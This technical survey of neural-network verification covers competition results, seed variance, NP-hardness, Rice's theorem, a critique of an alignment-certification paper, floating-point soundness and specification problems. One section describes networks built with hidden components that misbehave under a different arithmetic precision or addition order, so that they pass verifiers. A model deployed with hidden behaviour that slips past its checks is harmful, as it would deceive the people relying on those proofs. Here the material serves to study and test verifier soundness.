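
### The results of July 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points and answered 93.8% of the questions. A new tool, Vibecheck, came second with 2,278.6 points, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Vibecheck had no wrong answers in the main track, while 94 of NeuralSAT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

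SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation with optimised slopes, but it never splits. It answered 1,551 questions (46%) correctly and 14 incorrectly. Most of its correct answers were counterexamples. It found 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100 it proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

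The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it because its proposers had removed most photos with known counterexamples. A false proof could therefore go undetected. ACT's other results are also a reason for caution, since it answered only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 questions and gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks.

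The competition also introduced harder types of specification, using the query language of Roy and colleagues. One new benchmark tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone. Four verifiers found counterexamples in all 50 of its instances.

### The same training with a different random seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) shows that the seed can greatly affect how much a verifier can prove.

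In one experiment, ten small networks were trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with only the random seed changed, and training stopped when each network reached 99.4% accuracy on test images. The verifier α,β-CROWN then had up to five minutes for each of 100 test images. At a max-norm distance of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.057 points. In a second experiment, ten networks recognised frost in photos of the surface of Mars, and the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the distance.

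The choice of distance partly explains the large spread for MNIST. The average certified share falls from 81.6% at a distance of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. If one network typically tolerates changes of up to 0.0065 and another up to 0.0075, a test at 0.007 makes the first look fragile and the second robust, though their limits differ by only a quarter of a grey level. A photo also counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, so some of the spread may reflect how hard the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are.

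Le and Cao compare the spread with the improvements that 11 papers on certified robustness reported without confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, so a lucky seed might account for some of them. The comparison is indirect because the ten networks had ordinary training, and networks with certified training, which is designed to produce tight bounds, might vary less. Settling this would require repeating the papers' experiments with several seeds.

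A proof about one network is valid regardless of the seed used to train it, so an engineer might train ten networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed on the test data, and that the advantage may disappear on other inputs. To check, they split the 100 images into two halves. For MNIST, the networks that did well on one half almost always did well on the other, but for the Mars photos the link was much weaker. But with only 50 photos in each half, the sampling error is about seven points, as large as most of the differences between the Mars networks, so chance alone could have weakened the link. An engineer can avoid the problem by choosing the seed on one set of photos and reporting the certified accuracy on another.

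## Limits of proof: computing cost, undecidability and floating point

The best verifier in the 2026 competition left about 6% of the main track's questions unanswered. Better methods will settle some of them, but better engineering can't remove every obstacle. Any method that always gives the right answer must sometimes be extremely slow, unless a famous conjecture about computing is false. For programs that can run forever, no such method exists. A correct proof about a network also may not hold for the program that runs it, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the program rounds numbers.

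### Logic puzzles inside a network

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The class NP contains the questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The hardest of these are NP-complete, which means that a fast method for one would give a fast method for every question in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no such method exists.

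*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a verifier's basic question is of this kind. Given a ReLU network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, does any input meet them all? The argument turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, we choose "true" or "false" for each of several letters so that every clause holds, where a clause joins three letters or their opposites with "or". *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses an example with three clauses: (p or q or r), (not p or q or not r), and (not q or r or s).

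With 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", their method turns this puzzle into a network with four inputs between 0 and 1 and a single hidden layer of 11 ReLUs:

$$y = \sum_{x \in \{p,q,r,s\}} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)\big] - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-p-q-r) - \mathrm{ReLU}(p+r-q-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(q-r-s).$$

Each square bracket is the distance between an input and ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when the input is 0 or 1. Each of the last three terms subtracts 1 if its clause is false and nothing if the clause is true. So $y$ can reach 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The choice $p=0, q=1, r=1, s=0$ solves the puzzle and gives $y=2$. The choice $p=1, q=0, r=1, s=0$ makes the second clause false and gives 1. Setting every input to ½ gives 0.

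The specification "$y$ is always less than 2" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that could quickly decide every such specification could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and so every other problem in NP.

Sälzer and Lange had to repair the original proof. Katz and colleagues had added a component to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it accepted every value in between. They had also argued that the question belongs to NP because a computer can check a proposed input by running the network, but they hadn't shown that the input can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. In the repaired proof, the computer instead checks a proposed choice of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these choices are fixed, only linear conditions remain, and fast methods exist for those. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, and if their number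 stays below a fixed limit, the question can be answered quickly however many inputs there are. The question is still hard for networks with a single hidden layer. It is also still hard when the weights are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

### Hard in general, easy in particular

If P ≠ NP, the result rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast for all ReLU networks. It doesn't determine how long a proof takes for any one network, because hardness is a property of the whole family of questions. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to $2^{300}$ (about $2 \times 10^{90}$) combinations of on and off. But for one property, their verifier completed the proofs for 41 networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total.

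Even networks built from 3-SAT puzzles can be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 such networks, made from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. A puzzle with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ possible assignments, yet four verifiers answered all 100 questions correctly. An engineer who wants a proof about one network therefore has to run a verifier to find out whether a proof is feasible, and can make success more likely by training the network to be easy to verify.

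### What loose bounds miss

Incomplete verifiers avoid the exponential search by accepting bounds that are wider than the truth. To see how wide interval bounds can get, take a network with one input whose graph zigzags between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - \dots - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-9).$$

Between 9 and 10, all ten ReLUs are on. If the input varies by 0.1 there, the output also varies by 0.1, because most of the changes cancel. Interval arithmetic ignores the cancellation and adds up their sizes, which gives 0.1 × (1 + 9 × 2) = 1.9. The bound is useless because it is wider than the function's range, and each further bend adds 0.2 to the width.

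Choosing different weights can't always fix this. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any given radius there is a finite set of well-separated points that no network with one hidden layer can classify with interval certificates at that radius. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that deeper networks can have nearly exact interval bounds. For every continuous function $g$ on a closed, bounded set of inputs and every $\delta > 0$, some ReLU network approximates $g$, and its interval bounds on any box of inputs differ from the true minimum and maximum of $g$ by at most $\delta$.

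The idea is to cut the graph of $g$ into thin horizontal layers. The value of $g$ at a point is then roughly the thickness of a layer times the number of layers below the graph. For each layer, the network needs a switch that returns 1 where $g$ lies above the layer and 0 where it lies below. With one input, a switch for the interval from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-v)}{w}\right).$$

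If all the inputs lie between $u$ and $v$, both inner ReLUs are exactly 0, and interval arithmetic gives exactly 1. If they all lie more than $w$ beyond the same end, it gives exactly 0. For each layer, the network has one switch for every interval of a fine grid on which $g$ stays above that layer, and it caps the sum of these switches at 1. Interval arithmetic then leaves undecided essentially only the layers that $g$ crosses within the box.

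Accurate networks with tight intervals exist, so a lack of them isn't why certified training reduces accuracy. But the theorem's construction is far too large for images. Even splitting the range of each of our 150,528 numbers once gives a grid of $2^{150{,}528}$ cells, and the theorem doesn't show how training might find a smaller network.

Linear relaxation has a different limit if it treats each ReLU separately. In the small network of the previous section, it can't prove the true statement $y \le a + b$, because it allows each ReLU to return 0.5 at $a = b = 0$. Better slopes can't exclude this point, because each value of 0.5 satisfies every valid linear bound on its own ReLU. Only a condition that relates the two ReLUs can exclude it. α,β-CROWN adds such conditions, called cutting planes, during its search. In our example, the missing condition is $y \le a + b$ itself, so finding the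 right cut is no easier than the original question.

### Rice's theorem

A program in an ordinary programming language can run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

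For the proof, suppose that some method can decide whether any given program labels every photo in a collection correctly. Let $C$ be a program that does. For any program $P$, write a new program that first runs $P$, ignores the result, and then runs $C$ on the photo. If $P$ stops, the new program labels every photo correctly, as $C$ does. If $P$ never stops, the new program never labels anything. We could therefore use the method to decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

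This argument fails for a fixed image classifier, which performs the same finite list of operations for every photo and then stops, so it can't contain an arbitrary program that might run forever. If each number in the photo takes one of 256 values, there are also finitely many possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all. That would take far too long in practice, but the question is still decidable. Even with real numbers as inputs, the units of a ReLU network have finitely many combinations of on and off, and each combination leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve.

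Rice's theorem applies when a network is part of a system with unlimited memory and running time. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites results that certain idealised transformers can imitate any computer program, but concedes that language models with a fixed context length and finite precision fall outside the theorem. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a single method that works for every program, so properties of a particular program may still be provable. Agarwal gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which provably puts every list in order even though there are infinitely many lists.

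### "No Certificate for Alignment", premise by premise

Agarwal nevertheless concludes that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended, over an open-ended set of inputs. Agarwal claims that a certification procedure can have any two of these properties but never all three: soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractability (it is fast relative to the number of weights). Two theorems support this, a "semantic barrier" and a "statistical barrier".

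The NP-completeness result implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast procedure is sound and complete for all ReLU networks and all linear specifications. Agarwal uses the result to derive the semantic barrier for ReLU networks, which states that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable, and applies it to every non-trivial alignment property. That is too broad, because the result concerns arbitrary linear conditions on arbitrary networks, and some non-trivial properties are easy to check. For example, we can decide whether a network gives one particular photo a score of at least 0.5 by running it once. Agarwal also argues that a verifier has to reason about every linear piece of the network, and that the number of pieces grows too fast. But a single bound can cover a huge number of pieces at once, which is why branch and bound so often finishes early.

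The statistical barrier states that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. The argument has these steps:

1. A fast procedure has time to query the network on only finitely many inputs.
2. For any finite set of inputs, there are an aligned and a misaligned system that behave identically on that set.
3. The procedure must therefore give both systems the same verdict.
4. If it is sound, it rejects both, so it wrongly rejects the aligned one.

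The second step excludes systems with finitely many possible inputs, since two systems that agree on all of them can't differ in behaviour. This is a minor problem, because the argument needs only sets small enough to test in a reasonable time. The third step has a serious gap, because it assumes the verdict depends only on the answers to the queries. Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself, so it can also read the weights. It can therefore give different verdicts to two systems with different weights, even if they agree on every input tested.

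Agarwal's own example shows this. Each system has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and returns 1 if its input $x$ is greater than $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. The systems with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ differ only on inputs between those two values, so Agarwal concludes that no verifier can tell them apart without querying an input in that gap, whatever its computing power. But a verifier that reads $\theta$ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and almost instantaneous.

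Queries alone would also be nearly enough. The system's answer at $x = 0.05$ is 1 exactly when $\theta$ is below 0.05, so a single query settles every case except $\theta = 0.05$. Agarwal calculates that a verifier with $n$ queries must miss a share of at least $1/(2(n+1))$. That figure depends on moving the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the queries are fixed, whereas an engineer normally knows the specification before testing starts.

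Reading the billions of weights in a real network doesn't immediately reveal how the network behaves. The obstacle is the computation needed to draw conclusions from the weights, which the semantic barrier already describes. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method could decide every linear specification of every ReLU network, even over infinitely many inputs. So for a verifier that can read the weights, Agarwal is wrong to claim that the statistical barrier is independent of the semantic one and would remain even if P = NP.

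Agarwal also offers an experiment as confirmation. A network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs had to return at least 0.5 on a square region. Interval bounds proved this for a box covering 49% of the region but not for one covering 64%, and for the whole region they gave a lower bound of only 0.0002. This shows that interval bounds are loose. The looseness has nothing to do with queries, since interval arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs in one pass. The property may also be false, because the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. A complete verifier could easily check whether it holds, because the 32 ReLUs correspond to at most 32 straight lines, which cut the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece.

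The statistical argument is correct for anyone who can't read the weights. A customer who can only send inputs to a company's model can never certify it for all inputs by testing. Agarwal is also right that a safety claim should state which inputs it covers and which of the three qualities the method gives up. This advice doesn't depend on either theorem.

### When the program rounds

Most verifiers assume that the network uses exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating point, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the computer can't store $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. Evaluating $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. The order of additions in a neural network depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

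Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed program could return. They prove that interval arithmetic that always rounds its bounds outwards is theoretically sound. It is also practically sound if the verifier adds numbers in the same fixed order and with the same precision as the program. If the program may use a different order, its result can fall outside the bounds.

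To test this, they built five networks, each a recogniser of handwritten digits with small added components that respond to the precision or the order of the arithmetic. When the components switch on, accuracy on the test digits falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. Two of the networks react to precision, one misbehaving in 32-bit arithmetic and the other in 64-bit. The other three react to order, each harder for a verifier than the last. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images. They counted a hidden behaviour as detected if the verifier certified no image as robust.

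| Verifier | Precision | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |

No verifier passed every test, and Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the "harder" column to luck, such as bounds that happened to be wider. The last column is more a warning than a demonstrated danger, because the hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried. The precision result is more worrying, because switching a program between 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic is routine, and here it reversed the behaviour of a network that had passed verification.

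These networks come from an attacker who controls the weights. The danger is much smaller for ordinary networks, as Murray found for certificates based on Lipschitz constants. The certifier was formally verified and used exact fractions, but its proof assumed that the network also computes exactly. For three ordinary networks, Murray found pairs of inputs that broke the certificates, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the radii people normally use, a search through ordinary image files found no false certificate. Murray then altered the digit network so that its rounding errors grew about a million times larger while its accuracy stayed above 98%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and for 24 of them the search found a nearby image with a different label. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.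 Both counts are minimums, since the search may have missed other false certificates.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

One remedy is to include rounding in the certificate. A program that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant $L$ for the exact network's margin and adds a separate allowance $E$ for rounding, which must be valid throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$. The certificate requires

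$$\text{margin} > L\epsilon + E.$$

If the margin is 0.7 and $L\epsilon$ is 0.6, the label is certified as long as $E$ is below 0.1.

In 32-bit arithmetic, this reduced certified robust accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% for handwritten digits, but from 35.95% to 16.96% for CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's behaviour at higher precision before deployment allows a smaller $E$, and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. In 64-bit arithmetic, the allowance was so small that no certificates were lost. The method correctly certifies nothing for the altered networks. An earlier tool, GPUPoly, attaches an allowance to every multiplication. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's comparison undercounted its rounding errors.

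Murray's mathematics has passed a proof checker, a program that confirms each logical step. The certifier that produced these figures is a separate Python program that has no machine-checked proof, so a bug could still make a certificate false. The theory also assumes standard rounding rules, which some specialised hardware doesn't follow.

Claims of floating-point soundness also need to be checked for what they cover. The developers of the verifier PyRAT state, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that it maintains floating-point soundness. PyRAT uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which Murray describes as a remedy for errors in the verifier's own calculations. The proof by Szász and colleagues implies that this isn't enough if the deployed program adds in a different order.

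Engineers can also verify the program itself with tools made for ordinary software. These tools can detect errors that do not appear in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, always rises in exact arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues give a counterexample for 32-bit numbers in which it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. A network that is monotone by construction, with non-negative weights and this activation, can therefore violate its guarantee by a tiny amount when it runs on a computer.

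These tools are not ready for whole networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the pieces, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier can use a sound method and still have a mistake in its code. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it, but a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question about vision transformers, and no other tool could refute them. The answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The doubts about ACT's results in 2026 concern the same benchmark.

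*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with questions whose answers are known in advance. The benchmark has to hide its counterexamples from the quick search that most verifiers run first, so Zhou and colleagues choose a random point inside the norm ball around an input and train the network to mislabel it by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in the ball. They discard every case in which a stronger attack finds a counterexample, and mix in questions without a planted one so that developers can't assume that every property is false. The resulting 26 networks have 206 hidden counterexamples, which exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

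The 2026 competition included 60 questions of this type. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and 14 proofs. Its remaining answer was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the penalty dropped it to second place behind Vibecheck, which answered 53 questions without an error. NeuralSAT gave eight faulty answers. ACT did not take part in this benchmark, so its transformer results remain unconfirmed.

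Rounding also complicates the judging. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer overturns another tool's proof.

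Planted counterexamples can reveal bugs in a verifier, but passing the benchmark doesn't prove that the verifier has none. A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to write out each proof in full, so that a much simpler program can check it. Some verifiers already do this, and Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring such proofs from every tool in the competition.

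## Defining the set of cat photos

A verifier with no bugs and unlimited time would still need a specification. To prove that every cat photo gets the label "cat", someone first has to describe the set of cat photos in a form that a computer can calculate with. The case that nobody can do this at present rests on three premises:

1. A proof that a network labels cat photos correctly needs a definition of "cat photo" that doesn't depend on that network.
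2. Nobody knows a formula over pixel values that picks out the cat photos. People can pick them out, and so can other trained networks, though less reliably.
3. If a proof uses a trained network as its definition, the proof is only as good as that network.

If all three are true, nobody can yet prove the statement in its ordinary meaning. Researchers can prove only versions that replace the set of cat photos with some other set.

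### The premises one by one

Suppose we ignore the first premise and define a cat photo as any picture that the network $f$ scores at 0.5 or more. The specification becomes

$$f(x) \ge 0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ge 0.5,$$

which is true of every network, including one that labels teapots "cat". Milder forms of this circularity occur in real research. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared how steady two kinds of classifier are when a picture changes. They produced the pictures with an image generator, kept those on which both classifiers agreed, and used the shared answer as the reference label. That is reasonable for a study of stability. But if both classifiers mistake a sparrow for a finch, the result is a certificate for "finch".

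The word "known" matters in the second premise because a complete list of the cat photos would be a definition. The list would be finite, since there are finitely many pictures, but someone would have to judge every picture to write it. People can judge any picture they see, but a verifier computes bounds for a whole region of pictures at once, so judgments of individual pictures don't help it.

Defining cat photos by their similarity to a few examples is no easier than writing down a perfect cat classifier, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call a measure of distance aligned with human judgement if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. If we had such a measure for the classes "cat" and "not cat", we could take one photo of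 a cat and one of a teapot, and give each new picture the label of whichever is closer. By the definition of alignment, the label would always be right, so we would have a perfect cat classifier.

For the third premise, let $g$ be a second network that serves as the definition. The proof then doesn't cover cats that $g$ fails to recognise, such as black cats at night, and the specification requires $f$ to label anything $g$ wrongly accepts, such as certain teapots, as "cat". In the best case, a verifier proves that $f$ and $g$ give every picture the same label, so $f$ makes exactly the mistakes that $g$ makes. This could still be useful, for example if $g$ is a large network with a long record of good results and $f$ is a small one for a cheap camera, because $g$'s record would then apply to $f$ as well. That record is only evidence from past results, so the proof doesn't establish that either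 network labels cats correctly.

### Four awkward pictures

People also have to decide what they mean by a cat photo, and some pictures make this harder than others.

Whether a drawing of a cat counts depends on the purpose. Someone searching an album for cat pictures may want to find the drawing, but an automatic cat flap shouldn't open for it. Whether a lynx counts depends on what "cat" means, since a lynx belongs to the cat family but isn't a pet. The designer can choose the label in both cases, but the choice creates another problem of the same kind, because nobody has a pixel formula that separates drawings from photos or a lynx from a large tabby.

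A photo of a cat behind frosted glass may not contain enough information to identify the animal. If the glass is thick enough, a cat and a small dog can produce exactly the same pixel values. A classifier has to give both photos the same score, so no classifier can be right about every photo taken of a cat and every photo taken of a dog. The specification therefore has to concern what a picture shows rather than what was in front of the camera.

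The last case is a picture halfway through a gradual change from a cat to a dog. People will disagree about how to label pictures near the middle of the change, so a specification can accept any label for them.

Tramèr and colleagues build such a gap into their mathematics by letting their "oracle", which represents human judgement, decline to label a picture. They also asked 40 people to label handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Everyone who saw them agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. On digits that the researchers had altered to look like a different number, agreement sometimes fell short of the 70% they required for consensus. Restricting a specification to pictures on which 70% of people agree would remove most of the disputes, but "pictures that 70% of people call a cat" is no easier to turn into a formula than "cat photos".

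### Norm balls with the wrong pictures inside

The usual substitute for a definition is a norm ball around a photo that a person has labelled. The balls that researchers can certify on ImageNet are too small to cover everyday changes, such as a one-pixel shift.

Better methods might extend the radius, but larger balls can include pictures of other things. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photo with a pineapple, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry. These edits changed the photos by Euclidean distances of only 19 and 22, and random noise of the same size was too faint to see. A certificate at radius 20 for the goldfinch photo would therefore require the label "goldfinch" for a picture of a pineapple. The same thing happens with the max-norm. In an experiment they cite, changes of at most 16 grey levels made a photo of a cat look like the print on a shower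 curtain, another ImageNet class.

For a given photo, let $\epsilon^*$ be the distance to the nearest picture that people would put in a different class. If some picture of the same class lies further away than $\epsilon^*$, no radius is right, because any radius large enough to include that picture also includes one from a different class. Any distance that isn't aligned with human judgement has this problem, or at best an exact tie between the two pictures' distances, for at least one photo.

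A classifier with too large a radius keeps its answer even when the true class of the picture has changed, which researchers call excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues looked for this in MNIST classifiers, because only these had proven or apparent robustness at large distances. One came with a proof that it labels at least 87% of the test digits correctly at every point within a max-norm distance of 0.4.

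Within that distance, a person can add new strokes with a brightness of 0.4 and dim existing ones to 0.6, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This can be enough to turn a 3 into an 8. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit. For each of another 100 digits, a program found a similar digit of a different class in the training data, shifted and rotated it for the best fit, and moved the original as far towards it as the limit allowed. At least 70% of people agreed on the new label for 88% of the hand-edited digits and 37% of the automatically edited ones.

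The certified classifier kept the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, roughly as its proof guaranteed. But it agreed with people on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the digits edited by hand. The proof is mathematically correct, but its specification required the wrong answer for these pictures.

Classifiers without any defence did better than robust ones. Among the automatically altered digits that people now read as a different number, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51%, and one of the most robust networks agreed on 8%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports that training for robustness within a norm ball makes classifiers more vulnerable to changes of this kind.

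Tramèr and colleagues say such a network scores 99% on unaltered digits because MNIST is so tidy, with all the digits centred, upright and almost purely black and white. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8. Changes of up to 0.4 barely affect that number, since they can't brighten a black pixel past 0.5. The pixel count is another false structure in the sense of Thesing and colleagues. Tiny changes exposed the ones they studied, which were unstable, but a robustness test can't expose this one because it is too stable.

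These objections don't apply to very small balls. If every pixel in a cat photo changes by at most one grey level, people would still say it shows a cat.

### Moving the camera

Some everyday changes do have formulas. If $\kappa$ stands for a movement of the camera and $G(\kappa)$ for the picture it would take after that movement, a specification can cover the set

$$\{\,G(\kappa) : \kappa \in B\,\},$$

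where $B$ is a range of movements, such as all turns of up to five degrees. This set is a thin curve or surface in the space of pictures. A norm ball wide enough to contain it would consist almost entirely of noise.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, worked this out for flat objects such as traffic signs and runways. A homography is the rule that connects two views of the same flat surface. For a camera that turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, a point $u$ pixels to the right of the centre in the new picture comes from

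$$u_0 = F\,\frac{F\sin\psi + u\cos\psi}{F\cos\psi - u\sin\psi}$$

pixels to the right of the centre in the old one, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. With $F = 200$ and a turn of one degree, the centre of the picture moves by 3.5 pixels, and a point 112 pixels to the right moves by 4.6. The picture therefore stretches as well as shifts, which a simple sliding of the pixels can't reproduce.

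From this rule, Durand and colleagues compute limits on the value of every pixel as the camera moves, and pass the limits to a verifier. They took 100 pictures from each of three collections. The table shows the share for which the label was correct and provably stayed the same for every rotation of up to five degrees:

| Rotation of the camera | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
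| Tilting to one side | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pointing up or down | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turning left or right | 25% | 7% | 0% |

The traffic-sign checks also included movements of up to a metre. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the checks, so some of the signs without a proof may still be robust. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They proved it robust for only 16% of the pictures under camera movements of ten centimetres, and for 1% under rotations of one degree. Nobody had trained this network for robustness, so the figures measure how ordinary networks behave more than what is possible.

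For a cat, turning the camera is easier to describe than moving it. The formula for turning is valid for any scene, flat or not, because the camera stays at the same point. Moving the camera sideways reveals parts of the cat that the old photo doesn't contain. Even turning brings new scenery into the frame at one edge. The researchers usually filled this gap with black, so the set contains pictures that no camera would take. The choice of filling can affect the result. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, 34% of the CIFAR-10 pictures had a proof with black edges, and 42% had one when the edges mirrored the rest of the picture.

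Simple changes in lighting also have formulas, such as multiplying every pixel value by the same number. But every specification of this kind starts from an existing photo and describes only what else the camera might have recorded at that moment, so it leaves out every cat that nobody has photographed.

### Letting a generator draw the scenes

An image generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. A range for each number therefore defines a set of pictures, which can include scenes that nobody has photographed.

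Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a generative model to study a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft with a camera on its wing. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*.) Specifying the controller's inputs directly would have meant defining every list of pixel values that looks like a runway, which is the same problem as defining the set of cat photos. Instead, they trained a generator $G$ on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line, its heading error $\theta$, and two "latent" numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ for everything else that varies, such as how much of a painted dash is in view.

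The researchers then joined the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering commands for each cell, and tracked where the aircraft could go next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it, as long as the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the error is at most ten degrees, an aircraft that starts on the runway is also close to the centre line after 16 seconds.

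The proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw. Four numbers describe a very thin slice of all possible pictures, and a real camera image will almost never lie exactly on it, so the team measured how far each training picture was from the nearest one the generator can produce. This check showed that one version of the generator drew only the stretches between the painted dashes. A proof based on that version would have been mathematically valid without revealing that the dashes were missing.

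The check only compares the generator with its training pictures, which all came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. The system was also much simpler than a real one. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced the original pictures from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 pixels in grey. They also replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

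Some specifications use a second trained network to judge the output. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator takes a distance and four numbers for the surroundings, and draws a road with a car at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the input distance. If the generator draws the car too far away and the second network underestimates the distance, the specification can hold even though the picture is wrong.

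Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that the latent numbers of such generators have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which weather or lighting a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 covers. Their image model takes quantities such as light level as inputs, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. It also reproduced unseen pictures more accurately than earlier generators, with far fewer weights.

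Akinwande and colleagues tested their methods on a car that has to brake for an obstacle, using 10,000 starting cells, each a combination of distance and speed. An earlier team had left 38% of these cells undecided with an older generator that produces greyscale images. With the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in the other 3,464. With their own model, which produces colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, leaving 1,825 undecided. They state that no formal guarantee connects their model with a real camera, and so far they have compared it only with simulated images.

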